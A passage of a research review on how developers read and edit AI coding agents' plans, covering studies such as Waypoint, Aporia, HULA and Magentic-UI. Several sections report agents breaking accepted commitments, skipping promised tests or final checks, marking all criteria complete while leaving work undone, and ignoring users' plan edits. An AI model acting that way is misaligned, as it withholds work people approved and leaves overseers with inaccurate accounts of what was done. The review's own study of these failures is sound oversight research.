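For *Waypoint*, Ludwig Felder, Leon Cena and Chunyang Chen of the Technical University of Munich first interviewed 10 software practitioners from their own professional networks about when they request plans, how they read them and when they reject them. The interviewees often skipped planning for small changes and planned more for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components. One recalled that working without a plan had produced "a huge changeset that I cannot review".

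They often read these plans quickly. Six of the 10 described skimming, limiting their time or passing straight through the review, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One would read at most a page before accepting. Another said the agent's repeated requests for confirmation had got them into the habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" instead of discussing the plan.

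Skimming a plan can be reasonable, especially when the work is easy to undo. One interviewee spent less than five minutes on a plan but then inspected the code line by line. Others accepted plans they only partly understood because they could undo the changes or expected to check the result. But one interviewee thought that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

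Shallow reading is one of five problems the researchers identified. Another is that a plan can depend on facts that do not appear in it. Interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood their request but not whether its proposal would work, which was especially hard to judge in unfamiliar code. One agent overlooked a network restriction documented in another team's wiki and proposed a dependency that the restriction made impossible. One interviewee said other constraints existed only "in someone's head".

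The remaining three problems arise once a reviewer has feedback. Giving it through a chat is awkward. For example, one plan contained several numbered lists that each restarted at 1, so "change step 3" could refer to several different steps. An agent may also accept a correction and then leave it out of the code. The reasons for a decision can also be lost when the session ends, although some interviewees wanted to return to them weeks or months later.

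People sometimes accept a plan intending to check the result later, as they did with Copilot's suggestions. These counts come from 10 people in the researchers' own networks, so we can't use them to estimate how common skimming is.

### What a more structured plan changes

The researchers then built Waypoint, a code editor extension that turns the agent's plan into a document with fixed parts. The document first states what the work includes and excludes, then lists the code and documents the agent inspected and the sources it could not reach. Each phase ends with completion criteria, separated into those a command can check and those that need a person. Waypoint collapses details that only the implementing agent needs.

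Each important assumption comes with its basis, which may be code in the repository, a named outside source, a check that the agent will run later, or only the agent's assertion. For the sales export, one assumption might be that a particular function formats the dates on the page, with a link to that function. Another might be that no report has more than 10,000 rows, with no evidence, so the developer knows to check it. Each decision comes with the agent's reasons and the alternatives it rejected.

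The developer can comment on any passage, edit the text, change the criteria, or reject an assumption or decision. Anything she doesn't reject counts as accepted. The researchers chose this to avoid a series of confirmations that people would click through, but it gives an assumption she never read the same status as one she checked.

The researchers tested Waypoint with 16 people, mostly developers with five years of experience or less. Each participant planned one feature in Waypoint and another in the plan mode built into their agent, which was Claude Code for half of them and Codex for the other half. The researchers varied the order of tools and tasks. Both features were for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of the participants knew. One was a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks, and the other let users arrange the bookmarks in a list by hand. Participants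 worked on each plan until they believed the agent could implement it reliably on its own, then accepted it and stopped.

After the first plan appeared, review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the built-in modes, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Fourteen of the 16 participants took longer with Waypoint. Participants started 21 rounds of revision in each condition, so the difference came from longer rounds.

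The researchers divided everything participants wrote or changed into separate requests, questions and approvals. They counted 83 with Waypoint and 54 with the built-in modes.

| What the participant addressed | Waypoint | Built-in plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, completion criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Required software behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Implementation choices | 6 | 7 |
| Questions of clarification | 17 | 11 |
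| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| Presentation of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| Steering the agent or session | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of a particular part | 8 | 0 |

With Waypoint, participants spent less effort on making the plan readable and more on what the software should do and how to verify it. Part of this difference follows directly from the interface, since Waypoint has controls for changing the completion criteria, which participants used eight times. Users of a built-in plan mode have less reason to approve one section separately.

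Participants also had more than twice as much time to comment with Waypoint. Excluding requests about presentation and steering, they made 74 interventions with Waypoint and 34 with the built-in modes, or about one every 3.9 minutes of review in both conditions. Without the eight approvals, Waypoint's rate is slightly lower. So the structured plan doesn't seem to have helped people find things worth raising more quickly, but it may have made them willing to keep looking for longer, which could be just as useful.

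Participants still reviewed selectively under both conditions, and seven of the 32 sessions contained no coded intervention. But they preferred Waypoint. On a five-point scale, they rated their control over the work at 4.13 on average, against 3.25 for the built-in modes, and their ability to judge the plan's assumptions at 3.81 against 3.13. Their reported workload did not differ significantly, although the review took about twice as long. Participants had watched a tutorial on Waypoint's features and could probably guess which tool the researchers had made, which may have raised its ratings somewhat.

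### Whether reviewers understand more

After each session, participants answered three questions from memory, two about how the Karakeep code worked and one about how their accepted plan dealt with a particular requirement. Their scores did not differ significantly between Waypoint and the built-in modes, and neither did their ratings of how well they understood what the plan would change and why. Yet when asked to compare the two directly, 15 of the 16 participants said Waypoint had given them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

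A three-question quiz with 16 people can easily miss a real difference, and two of the questions were more about an unfamiliar codebase than the plan. But participants also became more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.88 against 3.38). Even without better quiz scores, this extra willingness was justified if the Waypoint plans were actually better, but neither the quiz nor the ratings can show whether they were or only looked that way.

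*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference with Aporia, a tool that asks programmers yes-or-no questions, such as whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. It keeps the answers in a list that the programmer can edit, and writes a set of tests for each one. Fourteen programmers each had 25 minutes to add a feature to a conference website with Aporia, and another 25 to add a different feature with Claude Code, which mostly proposed plans in the usual way. They made about three times as many decisions with Aporia.

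Afterwards, participants described how their feature behaved, without access to the code or the running website. When they had built the feature with Claude Code, an average of 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 4.7% when they had used Aporia. Some had not reflected on their design until they had to describe it. Seven participants expressed doubts when describing a feature they had made with Claude Code, and one of them said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

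This measure is probably more sensitive than the Waypoint quiz, since participants described an average of more than 10 rules of their own feature. But it depends on the agent's reliability as well as the programmer's understanding. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when the code let them open the paper's PDF. This participant may have remembered the decision correctly while the agent failed to implement it. Aporia's tests check the code against each decision, so some of its advantage may come from code that follows the decisions more closely rather than from programmers who know their code better.

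Questions also make decisions harder to miss. In a long plan, a reader can accept a choice the agent has already made without thinking of the alternative. When Aporia presents the choice as a question, the programmer has to answer or dismiss it. Programmers may still give it little thought, and one participant was "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

### What an approval rate can show

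*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes plan review at Atlassian, a large software company. Experiments with 14 or 16 people can't show what happens when a company of that size introduces it. Atlassian's system, HULA, starts from an issue in Jira, the company's tool for tracking work. It identifies the relevant files and proposes how to change each one. The engineer can edit the list of files and the planned changes, or give more instructions and ask for a new plan. HULA writes the code only after the engineer approves the plan, and the engineer reviews the code before opening a pull request.

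Atlassian gave HULA to 260 employees in early July 2024 and had expanded this to 2,600 by mid-September. Over two months, they tried it on 663 issues:

| Stage | Issues | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer requested a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
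| Team merged the pull request | 56 | 59% |

The researchers interpret the 82% approval rate as a sign that HULA generally plans well. But engineers who wanted to see what code HULA would produce had to approve the plan first, and the researchers counted anyone who didn't continue as having dropped out. The rate also doesn't distinguish between an engineer who rewrote half the plan before approving it and one who approved it unread.

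Even if every approval were a sincere judgement, the rate alone couldn't tell us how careful the engineers were. Suppose that they approve every sound plan. Then

approval rate = g + (1 − g) × (1 − c)

where g is the share of plans that are sound and c is the chance that an engineer stops an unsound one. If 82% of plans are sound and engineers stop all the others, the approval rate is 82%. If only 40% are sound and engineers stop just 30% of the unsound ones, it is also 82%. A high approval rate can therefore come from good plans, poor checking or a mixture of the two. A low one wouldn't prove that people were careful either, because in reality they sometimes reject sound plans.

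In the company's survey of 109 HULA users, only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the issue, and 36% agreed that the changes matched the approach they would have taken. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 82% approval rate, because the survey asked about HULA in general rather than particular plans and allowed neutral answers. The survey also went only to people who had completed the workflow at least once, so it excluded engineers who always stopped at the plan.

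Engineers didn't use HULA's button to open a pull request for most of the generated code. They may have approved bad plans, or the coding stage may have failed to carry out good ones. Some engineers may also have used HULA's option to move the code to a new branch and finished it by hand. Fourteen respondents complained that it was difficult to go back and change an earlier stage, so an engineer who found a mistake in the plan while reading the code couldn't easily go back and correct it.

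HULA ran on GPT-4, and current agents would presumably get more of the plans right. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA*, a later post that also invites readers to join a beta programme, reports about 900 merged pull requests. That is a much better sign that engineers found the system useful, but it adds no evidence about how they read the plans. To measure c, researchers would need to know which plans are unsound, for example by planting a serious error in some of them and counting how many engineers stop it. Neither Takerngsaksiri and colleagues nor the *Waypoint* researchers did this.

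### When plan review is worth the time

The main argument for reviewing plans is that errors are easier to fix before there is any code. Changing the CSV library took our developer one line. Changing it afterwards would have meant revising the export function and its test, then checking both again. A plan is also an instruction to the agent, so an error in it can make the agent's work worse. *Waypoint* cites an analysis by Shuyang Liu and colleagues of 16,991 agent runs, in which suitable plans helped agents resolve issues, but poor plans led to worse results than no explicit plan.

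Part of this argument is weaker now that agents can rewrite code quickly and cheaply. In the Waypoint experiment, an agent took an average of 15 minutes to carry out a plan from a built-in mode, at a cost of $3.29. When an error is obvious in the result, asking for another attempt may take the developer less time than reading the plan carefully would have.

Correcting an agent's code still takes the developer's time. Participants told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed something else. Like stating a requirement in advance, reviewing a plan is most useful when it prevents an error that is hard to see in the result, or one that would force somebody to read a large diff twice.

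Waypoint's reviews took 9.8 minutes longer on average. If a missed error wastes 30 minutes, as it did for the interviewee who skipped a section, the longer review has to prevent one such error in about every three plans to make up for the extra time. Preventing one in about every 50 plans is enough if an error wastes a working day. This rough estimate counts all the extra time as the developer's, although the agent spent some of it revising the plan. It also leaves out other benefits of the review, such as a better idea of which parts of the code to inspect.

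Developers seem to make a similar judgement informally. Fourteen of the 16 participants said that Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, but one would still use the faster built-in mode for a small bug. Participants in the Aporia study preferred to answer questions when they were unsure what they wanted or the task was critical, but preferred an ordinary agent for small edits. There is less evidence that the extra review improves the software. The tests of required behaviour in the Waypoint experiment could not show an improvement, because even agents working without a plan passed all of them.

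Reviewing a plan for longer won't reveal a constraint that the reviewer doesn't know about and the agent has no information about. HULA's results suggest that written requests can lack a lot of the information an agent needs. HULA identified 86% of the files that needed changing on a public set of programming issues, but only 30% on Atlassian's own issues. The public issues were typically about four times as long as Atlassian's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that Atlassian's teams share much of what they know in meetings and chats, so their issues may contain only a line or two. Atlassian's tasks also involved more programming languages and larger changes, so missing information probably explains only part of the gap.

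Waypoint's list of sources that the agent could not reach may remind a developer to ask someone. But the agent can't list a source it has no information about, which excludes anything a colleague knows but hasn't written down. The experiment couldn't test this problem properly because every participant was new to Karakeep and reviewed the plan alone.

One interviewee suggested putting plans into pull requests, so that colleagues can comment on them line by line before the agent starts. This takes colleagues' time and delays the work, so few teams would want it for an export button. A quick look by someone on the other team would probably have been enough to catch the dependency that the network didn't allow, but the developer would have needed a reason to ask.

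## Editing plan steps and sharing the work

The developer with the sales application edited her agent's plan when she replaced the CSV library. She could instead have accepted the plan and followed the agent's work, confirming or correcting each step before the agent went on. Or she could have taken over a step, for instance by writing the line that formats the dates, and left the rest to the agent. To edit a plan, she has to foresee a problem. To correct a step, she only has to recognise the problem when it comes up, but she has to be watching. To take over a step, she has to be able to do it herself.

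Unlike approving an action, confirming a step means judging that it is the right thing to do next as well as safe to run.

Any of these might improve the result, make the user feel more in control, or make her trust the agent more, and a tool can easily do one without the others.

### The argument for involving people

The usual argument for involving users in planning is that agents' plans sometimes contain flaws, and users can spot them and say how to fix them. The agent then carries out the fixes. By this reasoning, plans that people and agents make together should lead to better results than plans the agent makes alone.

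The argument depends on all of these premises. In a hypothetical case where users spot 60% of flaws, find a workable repair for 80% of those, and the agent carries out 90% of the repairs, user involvement fixes only about 43% of the flaws. The argument also omits the risk that users could make a sound plan worse.

### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people from Prolific. Everyone did the same six tasks in random order, in a simulation where no real money moved. The researchers supplied a sound plan for three of the tasks and a flawed one for the other three. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its accuracy is out of date, but the comparison between groups is still informative.

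The study had four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group had no say in the plan or its execution. Another could add, delete, rewrite and split steps before the agent started. A third had to accept the plan, but could let each action proceed, give written feedback, or choose the action and fill in its details themselves. The fourth could both edit the plan and control its execution in these ways. Participants earned a bonus of five pence for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

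The researchers rated each final plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered every requirement in full detail. They counted an execution as correct if it achieved what the task asked for, even with some harmless extra actions. These are the shares of correct executions:

| Task | Supplied plan | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
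| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | Sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages don't differ significantly. Involvement in planning significantly helped on the currency exchange task and significantly hurt on the alarm task. Involvement in execution significantly helped on the Japan trip task.

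In the currency task, participants had to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. Step 1 of the plan was to log in, and step 2 was to "conduct foreign exchange transactions", with the purchase listed under 2.1 and the sale under 2.2. But the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it logged in, bought the euros and stopped. To repair the plan, a participant had to press "Split step" at 2.2, which turned the sale into step 3 with its own action. People who could intervene only during execution never got this task right, because they could change an action but couldn't add the missing step.

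Most people who could have split the step didn't. The plan mentions both transactions and looks complete to a human reader. It fails only because of the rule of one action per main step, which the tutorial had explained. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, only 11% and 20% of participants said they distrusted it.

In the alarm task, by contrast, the supplied plan was correct. Participants wanted an alarm at 7:30 a.m. every weekday except Thursday, when it should ring at 8 p.m. The plan set the weekday alarm, cancelled it for Thursday and set the evening one. A participant might break this plan by deleting the cancellation, thinking that the evening alarm already replaced the morning one. The agent would then leave both alarms on for Thursday. Across all tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times.

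Average plan quality fell slightly with editing, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Part of the drop is because plans that started at 5 couldn't score any higher. But the TV repair plan started at 3 and also got worse.

Whether editing pays overall therefore depends on how often plans are flawed. It improves the average result when

f × g > (1 − f) × l

where f is the share of flawed plans, g is the gain from letting people edit a flawed plan and l is the loss from letting them edit a sound one. Pooling the groups, editing added about 11.5 percentage points on the currency task and cost about 13.5 on the alarm task. At those rates, more than 54% of plans would have to be flawed before editing paid off. These are the two tasks with the clearest effects, so the exact threshold means little. But f should fall as agents get better at planning, and needless edits then matter more. A better agent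 might also question a damaging edit, which would reduce l.

In the Japan trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could intervene during execution got the right result almost four times as often as those who couldn't, though more than three-quarters of those who could intervene still missed the error. Across all the tasks, people who intervened specified an action themselves more often (445 times) than they gave the agent written feedback (254 times). The same participants could do either, so it's unclear from this experiment which of the two helped.

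Involvement in planning did not make participants better at judging which plans to trust. The researchers called trust in a plan calibrated if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. All four groups scored 50 or 51% on this measure. Someone who trusted every supplied plan without reading it would also have scored 50%, because half of them were sound. General trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups either. Involvement made participants less confident in the plan, and they found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

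### Spotting the flaw

People who know they are looking for mistakes still miss many of them. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) gave 18 experienced data analysts three versions of a tool built on GPT-4 Turbo. One was a chat in which the AI solved the whole task at once and the analyst could only ask for changes. Another laid out the AI's assumptions about the data, then its plan, then its code, and the analyst could edit each one. The third worked the same way but went one step at a time, without a plan for the whole task.

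The researchers chose and altered the six tasks so that the AI failed all ten trial runs of each task in every version. One task asked for the five top-rated Nivea products. Without help, the AI missed that the dataset listed several Nivea sub-brands, and it didn't extract the ratings properly. With the editable versions, an analyst could correct an assumption about brand names directly instead of explaining the mistake in a new prompt.

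The analysts felt significantly more in control with both editable versions, and found it easier to intervene and to verify the result, but they didn't succeed more often or finish sooner. In 31 of 108 attempts, they said they were done while an error remained, even though the researchers had told them that their job was to find the AI's mistakes. This happened 13 times with the conversational version and 10 and 8 times with the editable ones. The difference isn't significant, but 18 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from editing.

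When analysts finished prematurely, the experimenter pointed out the remaining error, and they had to get the tool to fix it. Only seven of the 108 attempts ultimately failed, so at least 24 of the 31 premature finishes ended in a correct solution after this help. These analysts could usually describe a repair and get the AI to make it, but they had more difficulty noticing that a repair was needed.

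A newer model doesn't remove this difficulty. For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists work with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the dataset didn't record who had left. By default the agent made up a "left the company" label from some of the columns and then predicted it from those same columns, which produced a meaningless accuracy of over 90%. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 handed in one with this error.

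Participants who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem down and questioned assumptions, but they completed less of it. People who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. Participants chose how involved to be, so expertise may explain both their involvement and the validity of their solutions. The original assignment also allowed several days, while the study allowed half an hour, which disadvantages anyone who stops to check.

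People also have to look at a plan to spot its flaws, and they may skip it and go straight to the product. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, 12 interviewees received both a plan and a draft. Four read the plan first, five went to the draft, and three used the plan only for reference.

Showing people what a plan would do may work better than asking them to read it more carefully. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface in which GPT 5.1 plans kitchen tasks for a pair of robot arms. The user can run the plan in a physical simulation, see, for example, that a bowl dropped at the edge of a bin lands outside it, and change the position before the real robot moves. In a study with 35 people, participants felt more in control and found the robot more transparent with the full interface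 than with a version that hid the plan. One of the six people who tried *Plover* (2026), a tool for agents that operate graphical interfaces, found it mentally demanding to review every step and suggested previewing the expected outcome.

He and colleagues likewise propose showing the agent's predicted action next to each step of the plan. With this display, participants in the currency task would have seen a single purchase beside a step meant to contain two transactions.

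### Stating the repair and carrying it out

Better editing tools might help people explain how to fix a plan. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at an industrial research lab to fix faulty plans and use them to answer questions, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. The plans appeared as diagrams of connected steps. For four questions, each participant could comment on the plan as a whole or edit it by hand. For another four, they could also comment on a selected part, or have the AI merge or split steps. The study is recent, but its planner ran on GPT-4o, an older model.

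Participants answered 71% of questions correctly with the basic tools and 63% with the extended set. The gap was four answers out of 52, so it doesn't show that the extra tools did harm, and they did reduce the mental effort of editing. Participants apparently had little trouble saying what to change, since 169 of the 178 written comments told the planner what to do and only nine just described a problem. But everyone in the study used language models daily or constantly, so a typical office worker might find this harder.

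The researchers also gave each plan one point for each of three essential steps it included. Based on the average scores, the 104 plans missed 15 points in total, so at most 15 plans were incomplete. Participants got 34 answers wrong, so at least 19 wrong answers came from plans that included every essential step. Those errors arose in the details of the plan or in its execution.

To test the agent's part separately, He, Kim and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into correct plans and gave the planner an exact description of the repair. On arithmetic problems, the planner reached the right answer 84% of the time when it rewrote the whole plan, but only 55% of the time when it saw and rewrote just the selected part. For repairs that required a new step, the figures were 86% and 13%. A new step is useless unless later steps use its result, and it is hard for the planner to ensure that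 without seeing them.

However, when a tool rewrites everything after an edit, users may leave flaws they know how to fix. When the data analysts edited an early assumption, the tool regenerated everything after it and dropped their later edits. Kazemitabaar and colleagues saw participants avoid edits for this reason, and one worried about having to "read everything every time" after a small change.

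*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system for web tasks and tests it with a simulated user, a second language model that had a human-written solution plan. On 162 questions that required browsing and reading files, the system's accuracy rose from 30.3% without the simulated user to 51.9% with it. The simulated user commented on plans and helped when the agent asked, which happened in 10% of tasks. It also supplied the final answer when the agent had none, in 18% of tasks, so we can't credit the whole gain to better plans. The experiment supports the claim that agents can use good guidance, but it assumes that someone is there to give it, since the simulated user already had the solution and didn't have to discover a plan's flaws on its own.

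An agent may follow a plan without getting better results. In retail and airline tasks, *The Default Trap* (2026) found that supplied plans reliably changed which information agents consulted first, but success rates changed by between −6.7 and +5.1 percentage points compared with no plan, and none of these changes was clearly different from zero. These plans weren't repairs of known flaws, so the finding isn't evidence against repairing plans in general. But a user who sees the agent follow her edit still doesn't know whether the edit helped. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that an agent can fail by departing from a plan or by faithfully executing an unsuitable one, and that the final success rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

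### Preferences, pauses and taking over

People edit plans to suit their preferences as well as to correct mistakes. Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour, running three tasks at once. They ordered a pizza, collected tuna recipes in a spreadsheet file, and worked out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. Seven talked about editing plans before the work started, usually to add a personal preference.

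Users can edit a plan to suit their preferences without finding a flaw in it. A traveller who would rather spend another day in Kyoto than go to Disneyland can make that change without inspecting the agent's reasoning. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the same edit would have counted as making the plan worse, because the task required Disneyland. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the value of editing when the user decides what a good plan is.

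An agent may not follow a user's changes to a plan. Four participants who used Magentic-UI found that it followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it hadn't incorporated their changes. Ten changed the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. One complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

Users could also pause the agent at any time, operate its browser themselves and then hand back control. They did this when the agent was slow or mistaken, for example when it assumed that a visitor to the aquarium lived outside Washington State. Some also took over to explore something related or to keep control of passwords and other sensitive information. Better agents would need less correction, but users might still take over for these other reasons. Users did not always step in when they noticed a problem. One participant saw that the agent was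 getting aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study shows why people valued pausing and taking over, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether doing so improved their results.

When users take over a step, they don't have to describe the fix or rely on the agent to make it. The data analysts liked to make small code changes themselves, such as adjusting a threshold, and one described this as "taking over from the AI". Others held back because they hadn't written the code or feared that their change wouldn't fit the rest. With longer plans, people may prefer to leave the rewriting to the agent. In the *Waypoint* experiment, participants left 56 comments and edited the plan's text directly only twice.

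A takeover also creates work, because the agent has to find out what the user did. When a user takes control of the browser, Magentic-UI asks her to tell the agent about any changes. Cocoa, a tool for scientific research, avoids part of this problem by letting people assign steps to themselves or the agent in the plan. That works for steps the user knows in advance she wants to do, but it can't cover steps she takes over after the agent gets them wrong.

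## Where the agent's steps depart from the plan or the intent

The wrong dates in the sales export matched neither the accepted plan nor what the developer meant. A substep can also depart from only one of them.

An agent can depart from the plan and still meet the developer's intent. Suppose the plan has the agent write a new function for formatting dates, but it finds that the report page already has one and uses that instead. The dates now match the page, which is all the developer wanted. An agent can also follow the plan and miss the intent. Suppose the plan says to export every order in the month, and the agent includes the test orders that staff place to check the shop. The developer's totals are then wrong. In the example a participant gave Dhanorkar and colleagues, the agent likewise took the request too literally when it treated a break at T as one more stop.

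Researchers can find where an agent departed from the plan by comparing the plan with the code, but to find where it departed from what the user meant, they usually have to wait for the user to object.

### Tracing commitments into the code

The closest look at accepted plans comes from the second half of the *Waypoint* experiment. After the review, the researchers had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans. Each agent ran on the model that had written its plan and worked in a fresh copy of the project without human intervention. For each request that participants had made during the review and that had reached the accepted plan, the researchers checked whether the code, the tests or the agent's recorded actions fulfilled it. They left out requests that only changed the wording, as well as criteria that only a person could judge.

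There were 51 commitments from 13 participants. Of these, 22 concerned what the software should do, 18 tests or other evidence, and 11 how to build it. The agents kept 42 of the 51. They kept 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the built-in plan modes.

Six of the seven commitments that agents broke in the built-in modes concerned tests, a final check or delivering the work in stages. For example, one participant had the agent copy the task description into the plan word for word so that it could check the result against every requirement at the end. The accepted plan included this check, but the agent never did it. An agent can skip such a step without changing how the software behaves, so using the software won't reveal the omission.

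The researchers' tests didn't reveal it either. All 32 implementations passed every test, 15 for the trash folder and 13 for the manual ordering. One of them passed even though the agent had stopped after the server part, left out the web and mobile changes in its plan, and produced code that failed type checking (an automatic check that the parts of a program pass each other the right kinds of data). The tests covered the database and the server but not the screens people use or the background programs that handle search. They also had to be fair to 32 different plans, so they checked what the task required of everyone. Commitments are often things that one participant added, which a shared set of tests wouldn't be designed to check.

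The seventh broken commitment is the most instructive because the agent did part of what the plan said. For the bookmark trash folder, the program would record when a user deleted a bookmark instead of erasing it, and the code that reads bookmarks would have to skip those with a deletion date. The participant wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code individually, so the accepted plan began with a shared data layer, a single module through which the rest of the program would fetch bookmarks. The agent created the module but routed only one of the 83 places through it. It gave the others their own filters, spread across 34 files.

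The trash folder works with either a shared layer or separate filters, so a test that deletes a bookmark and then searches for it will pass. But separate filters make the program harder to change. Hiding archived bookmarks as well would take one change in a shared layer and dozens with separate filters. Anyone who adds a new page and forgets the filter will show people bookmarks they have deleted. A developer who skimmed the list of changed files would have seen the promised module and might reasonably have assumed the program used it.

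Much of the difference in broken commitments probably comes from what Waypoint tells the agent to do after a plan is accepted, rather than from people reviewing plans more thoroughly. Waypoint instructs the agent to work through the completion criteria and attach evidence to each, and most of the commitments broken in the built-in modes were about tests and checks. The instruction also adds time, as Waypoint implementations took 21.7 minutes on average, nearly seven more than the others. The 51 commitments came from only 18 planning sessions, and a single run can break several. The researchers report the counts without a significance test for the difference.

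The evidence records alone don't establish whether an agent followed the plan. The Waypoint agents marked as complete all 161 criteria they could check, but they still broke two commitments. One agent built the server part of the restore function without the screen the participant had asked for. Another set the order of a list at a stage of page loading that the plan had explicitly ruled out.

### How often agents leave a plan

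*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured departures on a much larger scale. The published analysis covers 21,120 agent runs, up from 16,991 in the version that *Waypoint* cites. Four models tried to fix real bugs from public projects. The standard plan told them to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. In other runs the researchers removed, added or reordered phases, repeated the plan at intervals, or gave no plan at all. The plan was part of the agent's standing instructions and nobody had negotiated it, so the study doesn't show whether an agent treats a plan differently once a user has edited and accepted it.

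The researchers scored each run from 0 to 1:

compliance = ∛(coverage × order × fidelity)

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that occur at all. Order is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus the number of other kinds of phase the agent added. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has a coverage and an order of 2/4 and a fidelity of 1, which gives it a compliance of about 0.63. The score doesn't measure how well a phase was carried out, so an agent that runs a useless test gets full credit for validation.

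Compliance differed a lot between models. When the researchers repeated the plan every five steps, the average compliance score on bugs the agent fixed was 0.92 for Devstral-small, 0.85 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.75 for GPT-5 mini and 0.71 for DeepSeek-R1.

Every model except Devstral-small tended to skip the test that reproduces the bug. GPT-5 mini skipped it mostly on easier bugs, where the description probably already showed the location of the problem, and kept closer to the plan on harder ones. For two of the four models, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed runs. For GPT-5 mini, failed runs followed it slightly more closely, though not significantly, perhaps because the model kept closer to the plan on harder bugs.

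All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan than with the standard one, but an incomplete plan could be worse than none. Without a plan, the models fell back on routines learned in training. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left this phase out. They seem to have treated the omission as an instruction to skip the tests. A user whose plan doesn't mention testing may therefore get less testing than one who gives the agent no plan.

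The harm from an incomplete plan depends on the model and on what is missing. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, whereas DeepSeek-V3, which often skipped validation anyway, did only slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1 had the worst results, but they are weak evidence about planning because the model often produced malformed tool calls. It did so on 349 of the 497 bugs when the researchers removed the reproduction phase, and on 413 when they only added a summary at the end.

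Sometimes following a sensible plan was the mistake. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard one, although only 4 to 16 of these held up when the researchers repeated the runs. In the cases they inspected, the plan had called for a reproduction test, the model had written a wrong one, and it had then kept patching the code without ever passing it. An agent that gave up on the test would have left the plan and served the user better. (The researchers warn that the models may also have seen some of these fixes in training.)

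*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested whether agents using three newer open-weight models followed plans they had written for themselves. A program counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between. The agents followed 12 to 25% of their plans for software issues and 42 to 68% for a set of web tasks.

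Longer plans survived intact less often. Qwen3.6 kept 48% of its shortest plans for software issues, 22% of those with four or five steps, and 6% of those with eight to ten. A constant rate of slips per step would produce much the same figures, so they don't necessarily mean that the agent loses track of long plans. If each step has a 74% chance of surviving, a plan with four or five steps survives intact about 26% of the time and one with nine steps about 7%. The agent may still carry out most of the steps in a long plan, and it may have good reasons to drop the others.

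### Misreadings in real sessions

None of these runs had a user who could object. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for objections in real conversations, analysing 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories, dated September 2024 to April 2026. About 14,800 came from chat histories that developers had saved with a tool called SpecStory, and the rest came from SWE-chat. The study included command-line agents, which the same team's earlier *Programming by Chat* did not.

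They looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. A language model read each session whole, because a complaint may only make sense in light of an earlier instruction, and it had to support every episode with quotations. A second pass rejected almost half of the 29,896 candidate episodes, leaving 16,118. In some of the rejected episodes, the model had flagged agent behavior that the developer never complained about. In others, it had made assumptions about events outside the log, such as assuming that the agent hadn't done something because the log didn't show it.

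Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. They also read 30 complete sessions and found that the method had caught most of the visible episodes. A model then labelled each episode with one or more forms:

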